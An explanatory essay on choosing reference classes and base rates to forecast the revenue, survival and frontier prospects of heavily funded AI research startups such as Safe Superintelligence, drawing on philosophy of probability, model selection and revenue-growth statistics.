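# Choosing reference classes to forecast the fate of well-funded AI startups

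## Reference classes and the new AI labs

Reference-class forecasting means predicting how something will turn out from the record of similar past cases. An insurer does this when it prices a new driver's policy from the accident record of drivers of the same age. The forecaster has to judge which cases count as similar, and this is hard for some companies, such as Safe Superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, promising a single product, a safe superintelligence, and no releases before it. By October 2026 the company had raised about $8 billion, employed roughly 50 people and had released no model, product or paper, according to *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, by FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

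A forecaster therefore has no sales to extrapolate and no test scores to compare, and must look at what happened to other companies. Safe Superintelligence is a venture-backed startup, like many thousands of others, nearly all of which raised far less. It also belongs among companies with very large early rounds, having raised $1 billion about three months after its founding. A famous scientist leads it, so it belongs with other firms that investors backed mainly for a founder's record. It is a research company without a product, as many biotechnology firms are for years. It also develops AI models, like OpenAI and Anthropic. All of these descriptions are accurate, but the companies that fit them have had very different histories.

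A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the case being forecast. The base rate of an outcome is the share of cases in the class where it occurred. If 30 of the 100 companies in a class closed within five years, the five-year base rate of closure is 30 percent.

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo, explains why base rates deserve attention. It distinguishes the inside view, in which people forecast from the plan, the people involved and the obstacles they can foresee, from the outside view, in which they set most of those details aside and ask how similar cases went. The paper's best-known example is a team in Israel, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum on decision-making. The members guessed that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then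 asked the team's curriculum expert about comparable teams. The expert recalled that around 40 percent had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The expert had already known this when guessing in the same range as everyone else, and the team ended up taking eight years.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a scholar of large construction projects, later set out the outside view as a procedure with three steps:

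1. Choose a reference class. It has to be large enough for its frequencies to mean something and narrow enough that its members really resemble the case.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in the class. An average is not enough, because the forecaster needs to know how often the extreme outcomes occurred too.
3. Place the case in that distribution, by deciding whether it looks typical of the class, better or worse.

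The curriculum team's choice of class took no effort, because one member had watched other teams at work. For Safe Superintelligence, the choice may determine most of the forecast, and philosophers have long argued about whether any class is the right one. The choice also affects where in the class the forecaster should place the company. If the class is all venture-backed startups, Sutskever's reputation is a reason to place the company well above the middle. If the class is firms led by famous scientists, every member has a founder like that, and a forecaster who moves the company up for his reputation counts it twice.

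### The neolabs

Safe Superintelligence is the extreme case of what investors call a neolab: a research-first AI company, usually founded by well-known researchers, that raises very large sums before it has much product or revenue. Six neolabs have each raised more than a billion dollars.

| Lab | Founder (previous employer) | Founded | Capital raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI), with two others | June 2024 | about $8 billion |
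| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin (Google DeepMind) | March 2024 | about $4.6 billion |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati (OpenAI) | February 2025 | more than $2 billion |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean (Google), with three others | August 2026 | $1.2 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver (Google DeepMind) | late 2025 | $1.1 billion |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun (Meta) | late 2025, launched January 2026 | $1.03 billion |

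Most of these figures come from FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, which lists Discovery Loop's first round as still open. Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* on December 2 that the round had closed at $1.2 billion. The launch date and exact sum for AMI Labs come from *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026) (roughly, "A hundred days after leaving big tech, they became unicorns"), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

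The funding total for Safe Superintelligence is less certain than it looks. It combines three rounds: $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 and $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2026. Nvidia and the lab disclosed no terms for the last round. The $5 billion figure in Seetharaman (2026), *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says*, came from a person briefed on the deal, though Bloomberg had reported the same number. Commercial databases are less reliable. FutureSearch found vendor profiles that put the lab's total funding anywhere from $3 billion to $14.1 billion, and an automatically generated page that credited it with $1.2 million in revenue, although it has nothing to sell. A forecaster who builds a reference class by downloading such records will import errors of this size.

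In a report on the neolabs, the venture fund Leonis Capital offers an explanation of why investors put so much into companies with so little to show. Most technologies that need years of research also need years to reach customers. Leonis argues that an AI lab can go from a breakthrough to paying customers in months, so investors accept research risk that they would refuse elsewhere. Leonis also treats a high valuation as a hiring tool. A senior researcher at OpenAI or Google DeepMind may have a retention offer worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and a startup can compete with that only if its shares look valuable.

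The same report is the origin of a much-repeated count of 119 neolabs, with $94.3 billion invested in them since 2024. The Chinese outlet Founder Park translated the report, and the translation appears in 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* ("When valuation becomes a recruiting tool", 2026). Leonis has a financial interest in the subject. Its newsletter, Leonis Capital's *The Thesis by Leonis*, calls it a "research-driven VC fund", and in August 2025 it secured $25 million for a new fund to back AI startups, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Raises New Fund to Back AI Startups* (2025). This interest shows most in its advice. Leonis calculates that if a lab ends up worth $100 billion, someone who invests today at a $32 billion valuation would make about 2.5 times their money, while someone who invests at $1 billion would make about 87 times. That may be right, but it favors the only kind of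 lab in which a $25 million fund could buy a meaningful stake.

Another weakness of the count is its breadth. 新浪科技 describes a set ranging from superintelligence labs to humanoid robots, drug discovery, military autonomy and small models for phones. Leonis sorted the 119 labs by how much it costs to find out whether the research works and how quickly a success would sell. Sixty labs, with 60 percent of the capital, are both expensive to test and slow to sell, and Leonis compares them with government programmes such as the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Only 26 labs, with 8 percent of the capital, look like the cheap-to-test, fast-selling companies that venture funds usually back. This matters for forecasting because "neolab" describes how a company raises money, and companies that raise money in the same way can be in quite different businesses.

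A second investor, Radical Ventures, has a much smaller number. Its *The Rise of the NeoLab* counted more than 40 neolabs that had raised $40 billion, defining them as startups that pursue long-term technical breakthroughs, typically with founders from the leading AI companies or universities. Kotite and Rosenberg, in *Radical Reads*, also date that total from 2024, so the starting year does not explain the gap. A narrower definition probably does, perhaps together with an earlier cut-off. Radical has a stake in the subject too, since it co-led Discovery Loop's seed round. Because both firms counted funding rounds, their totals unavoidably leave out researchers who tried to start such a lab and raised nothing.

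A simple rule can also group very different companies into one class. 虎嗅网 lists nine AI companies that reached a valuation of $1 billion within six months of their founding in 2026. One is AMI Labs, a good example of a new research lab, which raised its money on LeCun's name and planned to spend its first year on research alone. Another is Atoms, the robotics company of Uber co-founder Travis Kalanick. Atoms appeared in public in March 2026 after eight years of working in secret, and it contains a kitchen-rental business that investors valued at $15 billion in 2022. The only profitable company of the nine, the robot-hand maker AGILINK, began as a division of an existing robotics company. A survival rate based on these nine would mix new research labs with old businesses under new names.

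### Three questions, and why one class may not answer them all

A forecaster may want to know how much revenue a neolab will earn, whether it will survive, and whether it will ever build one of the world's best models. These questions may need different reference classes, because the past cases that inform one can be useless for another.

Revenue forecasters usually start with a company's current sales and apply the growth that past companies achieved from a similar level. For young companies, the starting figure is often a run rate, which is recent revenue, usually one month's, extrapolated to a full year. Only 16 of the 119 neolabs in Leonis's set have disclosed any revenue. Valuation is a poor substitute. Mistral, a French model developer with about $400 million in annual recurring revenue, and Skild, a robotics company with $30 million, were both valued at $14 billion. Safe Superintelligence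 has said that it does not intend to sell AI products in the near future, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：英伟达将向Ilya Sutskever的AI研究实验室投资50亿美元*, a Chinese news brief that cites Bloomberg. Multiplying zero revenue by any growth rate still gives zero, so the reference class for a lab like this has to include companies that spent years without a first sale. A database of fast-growing firms excludes those companies by design.

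Survival depends more on how much cash a lab has and what it spends it on. FutureSearch reports that Reflection AI rents computing power for $150 million a month, under a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice. At that rate, all the money it has raised would cover about two and a half years of computing, with nothing left for salaries. Safe Superintelligence has more money and about a fifth of the staff, but Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that it expects to have ten times its present computing power within 12 months. Ordinary startups mostly fail with little money in the bank, so they may be a poor reference class for either lab.

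What should count as survival is also unclear. Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in June 2025. The lab refused, and Gross left for Meta anyway. Other AI startups, including Inflection, Adept and Character, made licence-and-hire deals, in which a larger firm hires a startup's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the company, which still exists on paper afterwards. Leonis takes these deals as evidence that a strong team limits an investor's losses. That is a reasonable reading for an investor, but someone who wants to know whether the lab will still be doing its own research in five years might count the same deals as failures.

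Whether a lab will build one of the best models is a narrower question. FutureSearch dates a lab's entry to the frontier from its first model that ranks in the top five on a recognised index or, if the model is unreleased, that credible reports place in that class. It includes unreleased models because a ranking of released ones would miss Safe Superintelligence. Its median dates for frontier entry run from April 2031 for Safe Superintelligence to June 2039 for AMI Labs. Venture-backed startups in general are almost no help in estimating the chances, since hardly any of them tried to train such a model. The relevant past cases are the few organisations that did. Some, such as Google and Meta, were not startups and funded the attempt from their other businesses.

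Even among the six labs, it is not obvious which are attempting frontier entry. FutureSearch expects Discovery Loop to build mainly on other companies' models and to focus its own effort on software that runs research automatically. Dean's announcement leaves that open because it describes more than 5,000 automated "improvement loops", some of them aimed at the company's own models. LeCun rejects large language models as a route to human-level AI, and AMI Labs could succeed on its own terms with a system that would not appear in an index of text models. A forecaster who counts both labs as attempts at frontier entry, and later records both as failures, will lower the base rate for the next lab using two cases that may never have belonged in the class.

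## Why one company has many base rates

Safe Superintelligence fits several reference classes, and nothing about the company determines which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The English logician John Venn illustrated it with life insurance in *Logic of Chance* (1866). If eight in ten men aged fifty live ten more years, an insurer knows what to expect from a large number of such men. But when one particular man, John Smith, applies for insurance, the insurer has to decide whose figures to use. Smith is an Englishman, perhaps a farmer from Suffolk, and perhaps has tuberculosis, and each description has its own death rate.

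### Classes that nest and classes that overlap

Venn thought that the problem had a mild form and an aggravated form. In the mild form the classes sit one inside another, as Suffolk farmers sit inside Englishmen and Englishmen inside animals. Venn supposed that 99 in 100 animals die within a year, a figure that would badly mislead anyone insuring Smith, a consumptive Suffolk farmer. With a narrower class the insurer is right more often and makes smaller errors when wrong. Venn thought that only a practical obstacle prevents narrowing the class down to Smith himself, because averages need large numbers and Suffolk has few consumptive farmers. The insurer therefore drops one attribute at a time, losing some accuracy with each, until enough cases remain.

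Safe Superintelligence also belongs to several nested classes: AI startups that raised a billion dollars before having a product, all AI startups, and all venture-backed startups. Venn would advise starting with the narrowest class and widening it until it includes enough companies with known outcomes.

The problem is worse when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but benefits nine in ten consumptives. Both figures apply to a consumptive Englishman, but they can't settle whether he should go, because both could be true whether nearly all consumptive Englishmen died there or nearly all recovered. Venn admitted that in practice people would go by the consumptives' figure, because the state of a man's lungs probably matters more to his health than his birthplace. That reason comes from medical knowledge outside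 the statistics.

Choosing a reference class for a neolab is especially hard when the candidates are "companies with very large early rounds" and "research companies without a product". Some companies are in both classes, but many are in only one, and the first class could easily have a high survival rate while the second has a low one.

Counts from overlapping reference classes can sometimes settle an individual case. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) retells an example in which 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only ten pay. Ten of the crowd are former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout. The chance that he paid seems to be 1 percent, 90 percent or 67 percent, depending on whether he is classed as an attendee, a former scout or a Canadian. Roth and Tolbert use the example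 to show what happens when nobody has data on the narrowest class. Here, though, the counts show that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers, but only ten people paid, so someone must appear in both counts, and Alfred is the only person who belongs to both classes.

A forecaster who has the company lists behind two base rates can check them for the same kind of overlap, which the percentages alone don't show. This check helps less with neolabs, because the overlapping companies are mostly the neolabs themselves, whose outcomes aren't known yet.

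### Reichenbach's rule and Salmon's

The problem owes its name to the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach, who discussed it in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). His rule was to use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". He saw no formal solution for overlapping classes and thought the only option was to collect figures on the overlap.

Taken literally, Reichenbach's rule splits classes by attributes that don't matter. A University of Kent blog post asks how likely a particular house is to burn down, and considers figures for all British houses, for brick houses, and for brick houses in London with blue front doors. The rule would favor the blue-door class if it had enough houses. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, accepts the rule but says nobody should narrow a class by an attribute that makes no difference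 to the outcome.

Wesley Salmon, an American philosopher, had built a similar idea into his own rule. He called a class homogeneous if dividing it further by a relevant factor would not change the probability of the outcome, and he advised using the broadest homogeneous class. If door color has no bearing on fire, the forecaster can put houses with blue doors back in with the rest and have more cases without losing accuracy. A forecaster following Salmon's rule therefore has reason to stop narrowing the class earlier than one following Reichenbach's, who continues until the data run out.

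It is hard to know when a class is homogeneous. Roth and Tolbert object that Salmon's condition covers every possible way of dividing the class, so no finite set of data can confirm it. Doctors use classes without such confirmation. The Kent post describes British guidance from 2011 that recommended different first drugs for high blood pressure depending on whether patients were over 55 and whether they were of African or Caribbean family origin. Patients within a group could still vary, as long as the groups differed enough to change the choice of drug.

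Salmon's rule has a further weakness for startups. A company's founding year, sector, funding, research costs and founder's record all plausibly affect whether it survives. If the class has to be divided by each of these, the broadest homogeneous class may contain very few companies, possibly only one.

### What a narrower class costs

The price of narrowing is easy to calculate. If a share *p* of the companies in a class had some outcome, and the class contains *n* companies, the standard error of that share is

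√( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* )

The standard error is roughly how far chance alone typically moves the observed share from the underlying rate. Suppose 20 percent of a class closed within five years. With 1,000 companies, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. With 100 it is 4 points, and with 10 about 13. To halve the error, a forecaster needs four times as many companies.

An error of 13 points can reverse a conclusion. If the true closure rate is 20 percent, a class of ten companies will show no closures about one time in nine, and four or more about one time in eight. To distinguish a 20 percent closure rate from a 30 percent one, with a difference twice its standard error, a forecaster needs about 150 companies in each class. Leonis Capital counted 119 neolabs, which would be too few even if all of them had already succeeded or failed.

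The formula also fails just where a neolab forecaster would need it. If all six of the labs that have raised more than a billion dollars were still open in five years, the observed closure rate would be zero, and the formula would give a standard error of zero. A better approach is to find the highest true closure rate that would still leave all six open one time in twenty. By that test, six survivors out of six would be compatible with a five-year closure rate anywhere from zero to about 39 percent.

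All these figures assume that the companies' fates are independent. Ten AI labs that raised money in the same boom, from some of the same investors, are likely to run into trouble together, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

The base rate of a large reference class may be wrong for the company being forecast, and adding more companies to the class won't fix that. Suppose 35 percent of labs like Safe Superintelligence close, compared with 20 percent of venture-backed startups. An estimate based on 1,000 startups would be precise but about 15 points too low, while an estimate based on ten similar labs would be right on average but have a standard error of 15 points. By the usual measure, root-mean-square error, the two estimates are about equally inaccurate.

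If the labs' true rate were 25 percent, the 1,000 startups would give a far better estimate, off by about 5 points compared with about 14 for the ten labs. So the better class depends on how much the labs differ from ordinary startups. The only direct evidence of that difference is the record of the ten labs, which are too few to measure it. Partial pooling, which pulls the rate in a small class toward the rate in a larger one, is a compromise, but it needs some estimate of the same unknown difference.

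### Other accounts of probability

Venn and Reichenbach both took a probability to be a frequency in a class of cases, so their probabilities depend on the class. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the other main definitions of probability have the same problem. The table applies his point to a neolab's chance of surviving.

| Account | What a probability is | How the choice of class returns |
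|---|---|---|
| Classical | The share of equally possible cases in which the outcome occurs | Someone must list the cases. "Survives" and "closes" give one half. Adding "another company buys it" and "its leaders leave in a licence-and-hire deal" gives one quarter. |
| Logical | The degree to which evidence supports a statement | The answer changes with the evidence included, and in some versions with the language that describes it. |
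| Propensity | The tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome | "A lab with $8 billion" and "a lab with no product" describe the same set-up and may have different tendencies. |
| Subjectivist | A person's degree of belief | If beliefs ought to match known frequencies, the person has to decide which frequencies. |

Some versions of these accounts avoid the reference class problem, but Hájek calls them "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why anyone should use probabilities as a guide to action. The clearest example is the most permissive kind of subjectivism, which the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti held. It requires only that a person's beliefs be coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, so that no series of bets based on them is guaranteed to lose. *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (Devanesan, 2023) points out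 that someone could then coherently believe there is a 99 percent chance that the sun will explode tomorrow, provided they gave a 1 percent chance to its not exploding. A forecaster who holds this view never has to choose a reference class, but their forecasts need not be based on what has happened to any company.

Hájek's own remedy is to treat conditional probability, the probability of A given B, as basic. Textbooks usually define it from plain probabilities, as the probability of both A and B divided by the probability of B. On Hájek's view, John Smith has one probability of surviving in Madeira given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive. The two don't conflict, because there is no single probability of his survival, independent of any class, that both must match.

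Hájek calls this the metaphysical half of the problem and thinks it can go away in this manner. He concedes that an epistemological half remains, because Smith must still know which conditional probability to use when deciding whether to sail. An investor in Safe Superintelligence is in the same position. The survival rates of venture-backed startups and of heavily funded research companies can both be correct, but the investor still needs one number to decide what to pay.

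Devanesan responds to another philosopher's subjectivist proposal to treat medical risks as degrees of belief. He accepts that this works in a simple case. If 3 percent of a population have a heart attack within ten years, and a doctor knows only that a patient belongs to that population, the doctor should believe that her risk is 3 percent. But if she also smokes, has diabetes or is an athlete, the doctor knows of several classes with different rates, and usually has no figures for people with her exact combination of traits. Devanesan compares this with a patient who takes two drugs. Their separate effects may add up, cancel out or do harm together, and he argues that someone with no evidence on how they interact has no rational way to arrive at a probability.

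That conclusion seems too strong for forecasting. As Devanesan recognises, the doctor still has to treat the patient. A subjectivist can reply that the task is to form a belief from everything one knows, using each class's rate and a guess about how the factors combine as evidence, rather than to choose a single class. Forecasters who weight several classes by their similarity to the case do roughly this. Others can criticise the guess, and the forecaster can check how good it was once the outcome is known. But two careful people may still arrive at different numbers, and on a question about 2031, they may have to wait until 2031 to find out whose guess was better.

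### Choosing a class by statistical criteria

Lawyers have a more pressing version of the problem, since the other side will always propose a different class. *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (2009), by law professor Edward Cheng, gives the example of a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. To do that, she needs a baseline risk. Her lawyers will propose the rate for women under fifty with no family history of cancer, which is low. The defense will point out that she smokes, which puts her in a class with a higher rate. A class defined by everything known about her would contain only her, so nobody could calculate a rate from it. Cheng doubts that jurors' common sense will help much. They would reject a class of women who own blue handbags and like sushi, but competent lawyers will only propose classes that sound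 reasonable.

In *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009), Cheng treats the choice of reference class as what statisticians call model selection. To predict students' grades from their hours of study, a statistician could draw a straight line through the data or a very wiggly curve. The wiggly curve will fit these students better but the next group worse, because it follows noise in the data. Cheng argues that a very narrow reference class also picks up noise, because it takes too many attributes into account, while a very broad one leaves out information in the data. Statisticians have formulas for striking this balance, which a court could apply to reference classes.

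The best-known formula is the Akaike information criterion, named after the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of quantities the model estimates from the data, and *L* is the likelihood, the probability that the fitted model gives to the outcomes that occurred. A better fit lowers the score, and each extra quantity adds two. The model with the lowest score is preferred.

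In an invented example, 20 of 100 startups closed. Famous scientists founded 20 of the 100, and 2 of those closed, compared with 18 of the other 80. A forecaster can treat all 100 as one class and estimate a single closure rate of 20 percent, or split them by founder and estimate two rates, 10 percent for the startups founded by famous scientists and 22.5 percent for the rest.

| Companies in the data | AIC with one class | AIC with two classes | Better choice |
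|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 102.1 | 102.3 | One class |
| 1,000, in the same proportions | 1,002.8 | 987.1 | Two classes |

With 100 companies, the split improves the fit by 1.8 but adds a penalty of 2, so it is not quite worth making. With 1,000 companies and identical percentages, it improves the fit by nearly 18. The criterion therefore allows narrower classes as the data grow, roughly as Venn recommended, but with a definite rule for when to stop. The single class's lower score at 100 companies means only that the sample is too small to show a difference of this size reliably, so scientists' companies may still differ from the others.

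Cheng acknowledges that the criterion only compares the classes people have proposed and cannot find the best possible class. This hardly matters in court, because a judge only has to decide which side's proposal is better. But a forecaster working alone has no opponent to propose a rival class, and might compare three poor ones and feel reassured by the best of them.

Each candidate class also needs a justification that doesn't come from the data. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, a 2023 article in *Philosophy of Science*, argues that criteria like Akaike's cannot correct for overfitting when someone designs the model after seeing the results, or tries a great many models without an independent reason for each. This is a serious worry with AI labs, since everyone who builds a class already knows how OpenAI and Anthropic turned out. A forecaster who defines a class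 as "labs founded by people who left a leading lab over its direction" has probably thought of Anthropic first. Akaike's formula adds a two-point penalty for the extra rate but no penalty for choosing the definition to fit the data.

The penalty depends on an assumption. John Norton, a philosopher of science, argues in *Model Selection* that the formula's apparent reward for simplicity stands in for a background assumption, chiefly that the data come from some hypothesis within the model under test. In the example above, that would mean that companies close independently of one another, each at its class's rate. A year in which investors stop funding AI would break that assumption.

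James Franklin, a mathematician who replied to Cheng, calls the Akaike approach respectable but "arguably not well grounded in theory". He prefers to find which features are correlated with the outcome, then use the class of cases that share all of them. He describes cross-validation, which involves leaving out one case at a time and checking how well the rest predict it, as a way to decide how closely a model should follow the data. Forecasters can use this method to test a way of choosing classes on companies whose fates they already know.

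Franklin's discussion of Charles Shonubi, a drug smuggler whose case Cheng also uses, shows how much relevance can depend on prior knowledge. To estimate how much heroin Shonubi had carried on seven earlier trips, the court used the amounts found on other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same New York airport in the same period. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector, but prior knowledge was enough to reject toll collectors as a reference class without a formula. However, the court's data came only from smugglers who had been caught, while the question was about trips on which Shonubi had not been caught. A class can match a case on every feature listed as relevant and still differ in how its members got into the records.

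Franklin also has no general answer when too few cases share all the relevant features. He borrows an example in which 99 percent of Texans are millionaires, 1 percent of philosophers are, and Jones is a Texan philosopher. He writes that how to combine the two figures is an unsolved problem, and that any combination will be unreliable when they are this far apart.

The Akaike score adds up the fit over every company in the data, but someone forecasting Safe Superintelligence cares about the few companies like it. A reference class that predicts startups well overall can predict those companies badly.

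### One forecast or thousands

Roth and Tolbert accept that data cannot settle the probability of a single event, such as whether a particular woman will die within the year. They call this the individual reference class problem. But they show that when an insurer or a hospital makes such predictions for many thousands of people and has enough data, two equally well-supported statistical models cannot keep disagreeing about a large share of those people.

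They begin with consistency. A model is consistent with a class if its average prediction for the members is close to the share of them who actually had the outcome. Computer scientists have shown how to build a model that is consistent with a long list of classes at once, including overlapping ones. Now suppose that two such models still disagree about many cases:

1. Collect the cases on which they differ by more than some tolerance, and separate those where the first model's prediction is higher from those where the second's is. At least one of the two groups must be fairly large.
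2. Treat that group as a new reference class, and look at what actually happened in it. If one model predicts an average closure rate of 10 percent and the other 30 percent, at least one must be wrong by 10 points or more, whatever the real rate was.
3. Correct the model that is wrong. Its average squared error goes down by at least a certain amount.
4. Repeat. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the process has to stop, and it stops only when the models agree about nearly every case.

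Unlike Cheng's method, this does not require anyone to think of the decisive class in advance, because the disagreement between the models supplies it. Roth and Tolbert estimate that the procedure needs about 34,000 data points for two fairly accurate models to end up within 5 percentage points of each other on 95 percent of cases, with 95 percent confidence. That number does not grow with the amount of information recorded about each case.

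More powerful models do not remove the individual problem. Roth and Tolbert argue that equally accurate deep neural networks often give the same individual different predictions. They were replying to Oliver Buchholz, another philosopher, who had suggested that such networks might avoid the problem because they can learn from many features without overfitting.

A forecaster of six neolabs is well within the individual situation, and looser standards don't help much. The expression that gives 34,000 cases also gives about 3,000 for agreement to within 10 points on 90 percent of cases, and about 265 for agreement to within 20 points on 80 percent. These are only orders of magnitude, since the expression leaves out constants. Even so, 119 neolabs would be too few for the loosest standard, and hardly any of them have a final outcome to learn from.

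Adding ordinary startups, of which tens of thousands have known histories, would reach the required scale but would not ensure that the models agree about neolabs. The guarantee allows the models to disagree about 5 percent of cases, and 119 neolabs are only about a third of 1 percent of a set of 34,000 companies. Two models could complete the procedure, agree closely about almost every startup, and still give opposite forecasts for every neolab. The theorem also assumes that the data come from the same population as the cases to predict, and past startup records contain very few companies that raised a billion dollars before they had a product.

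The large databases are still useful for estimating how often ordinary startups close and for catching models that get this wrong. Going from that rate to a forecast for Safe Superintelligence requires a judgment about how much such a company differs from the rest, and most of the disagreement is about this step. Asking more questions about the same labs does not make up for having so few of them. Six labs, three questions and five dates would make ninety forecasts, but a single event, such as a collapse in funding for AI research, could decide most of them at once.

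## Forecasting revenue from the growth of past companies

Of the three questions, the one about revenue has the most past cases to draw on, because American public companies must report their sales and databases hold the figures back to 1950. The neolabs don't yet sell enough to be compared with those companies. OpenAI does, and it has told investors how fast it expects to grow, so it is the best available test of the method.

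In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI projected sales of $145 billion for 2029, up from $3.7 billion in 2024. The compound annual growth rate, the constant yearly growth that would carry the first figure to the second, is

(145 ÷ 3.7)^(1/5) − 1 = 1.08, or 108 percent

OpenAI's sales would have to slightly more than double every year for five years. In *Bayes and Base Rates*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2026) of Counterpoint Global, an investment team at Morgan Stanley, asked how often companies of OpenAI's size had done that.

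### Companies that started with $2 billion to $5 billion

Their reference class is every US public company that had between $2 billion and $5 billion in sales, in 2024 dollars, at some point since 1950. They measured a company's growth over five years for each year in which its sales fell in that range, so a company that stayed in the range for ten years counts as ten observations. The class has 18,897 of these firm-period observations from 2,229 companies. Sales grew 7.0 percent a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10.6 percentage points. OpenAI's projection of 108 percent a year is about 9.5 standard deviations above the mean, and no company in the class grew that fast.

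The result hardly depends on the starting year. By the end of 2025, OpenAI expected about $13 billion in sales for that year and had projected $200 billion for 2030, which requires growth of 72.7 percent a year. Among almost 3,700 observations of companies that started with $10 billion to $15 billion in sales, Mauboussin and Callahan found none that grew so fast. They still found none after lowering the minimum to $6.5 billion and removing the upper limit, which gave more than 16,400 observations.

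OpenAI soon raised its revenue projections to $184 billion for 2029 and $284 billion for 2030. *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) puts the implied growth at 118 percent a year from 2024 to 2029 and 85 percent a year from 2025 to 2030. With another year of data, the paper's reference class had 19,264 observations. The closest precedent was America Online, which grew 103 percent a year from 1997 to 2001 by merging with Time Warner, whose sales were more than five times its own. Most of the 25 fastest cases in the class also grew mainly through mergers and acquisitions. The exceptions are mostly from this century and include Alphabet, Block and Tesla. Growth like OpenAI's, from selling its own products, therefore has even fewer precedents than the class suggests.

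Neither paper treats this history as proof that OpenAI will fall short. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while Facebook took four and a half years. OpenAI's sales grew about 255 percent in 2025. Companies that invest mostly in intangible assets, such as software and research, have grown faster than others, though with more variation. But the 75 years of data already include the integrated circuit and the commercial internet, which people also expected to change everything. AI labs also depend on building data centers, and construction projects often run late. Mauboussin and Callahan use the base rate as a starting belief for investors to revise as results come in.

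### Narrower classes

Some readers of the February paper asked whether a class of technology companies would be a fairer comparison. In May, Mauboussin and Callahan tried three such classes, keeping the same starting sales and years.

| Class | Observations | Mean growth per year | Standard deviation | How far 108 percent lies above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US public companies | 19,264 | 6.9% | 11.1 points | 9.1 standard deviations |
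| Information technology | 1,610 | 6.1% | 13.3 points | 7.7 standard deviations |
| Software and services | 580 | 5.1% | 14.7 points | 7.0 standard deviations |
| Software | 350 | 5.4% | 14.7 points | 7.0 standard deviations |

Technology companies of this size grew a little more slowly on average than the rest, but their growth rates varied more. This wider spread makes the projection look less extreme in the narrower classes.

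Mauboussin and Callahan suspect that people ask for narrower classes because of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific scenario likelier than a broader one that includes it. In the best-known example, by Amos Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most then say that she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Similarly, the full sample already includes every software company, so no subset can contain a company that grew faster than the fastest one in the full sample.

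That is correct about the fastest company, so a class of software companies will not contain a precedent for 108 percent. But a base rate is a frequency, which can easily be higher in a subset than in the whole. In the invented example below, the classes are about as large as the real ones, and the outcome is growth of more than 40 percent a year.

| Class | Observations | Grew more than 40 percent a year | Share |
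|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 350 | 14 | 4.0% |
| All other companies | 18,650 | 76 | 0.4% |
| All companies | 19,000 | 90 | 0.5% |

The conjunction rule holds here. Observations that are both software and fast-growing make up 14 of 19,000, or 0.07 percent, which is less than the 0.5 percent that are fast-growing. But someone forecasting a software company already knows that it is one, so they need the share of software companies that grew fast. That share is 4 percent, about eight times the rate for the whole class. Similarly, in Linda's case, the conjunction rule allows for the possibility that feminists are likelier than other people to be bank tellers.

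The real figures suggest that something like this happens. Software's mean is 1.5 points lower than the whole class's, but its standard deviation is 3.6 points higher, and a wider spread around a similar mean usually puts more companies at both extremes. If growth rates followed a normal curve, the share of observations above 40 percent a year would be about 0.9 percent for software and 0.14 percent for all companies. They don't, so those shares are unreliable, but software probably does have the larger share. Narrowing the class can therefore tell a forecaster something about fast growth in general, even though it can't add a case of 108 percent.

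### Why nine standard deviations is not a probability

On a normal curve, an outcome seven or more standard deviations above the mean happens once in about 780 billion trials. Mauboussin and Callahan quote those odds but warn that they do not apply literally, and in their data very fast growth is far more common than a normal curve predicts. An endnote to their February paper reports that about 0.1 percent of their observations, or roughly 19 cases, showed growth of 55 to 60 percent a year. A normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation puts about one case in 375,000 in that band, so a sample of this size should contain none. AOL's 103 percent growth is 8.7 standard deviations above the mean, which a normal curve makes a one-in-400-quadrillion event, yet it occurred once in fewer than 20,000 observations.

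Growth rates have fat tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than a normal curve allows. Fat tails can arise from a mixture of two kinds of company. Suppose that 99 in 100 companies have growth rates with a standard deviation of 8 points, while the hundredth, which has merged with a rival or benefited from a boom, comes from a group with a standard deviation of 50 points. The standard deviation of the mixture is only 9.4 points, since most companies are of the first kind. Yet about one company in 2,700 will be at least 9.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with one in a billion trillion under a normal curve, and nearly all of these companies will be of the second kind.

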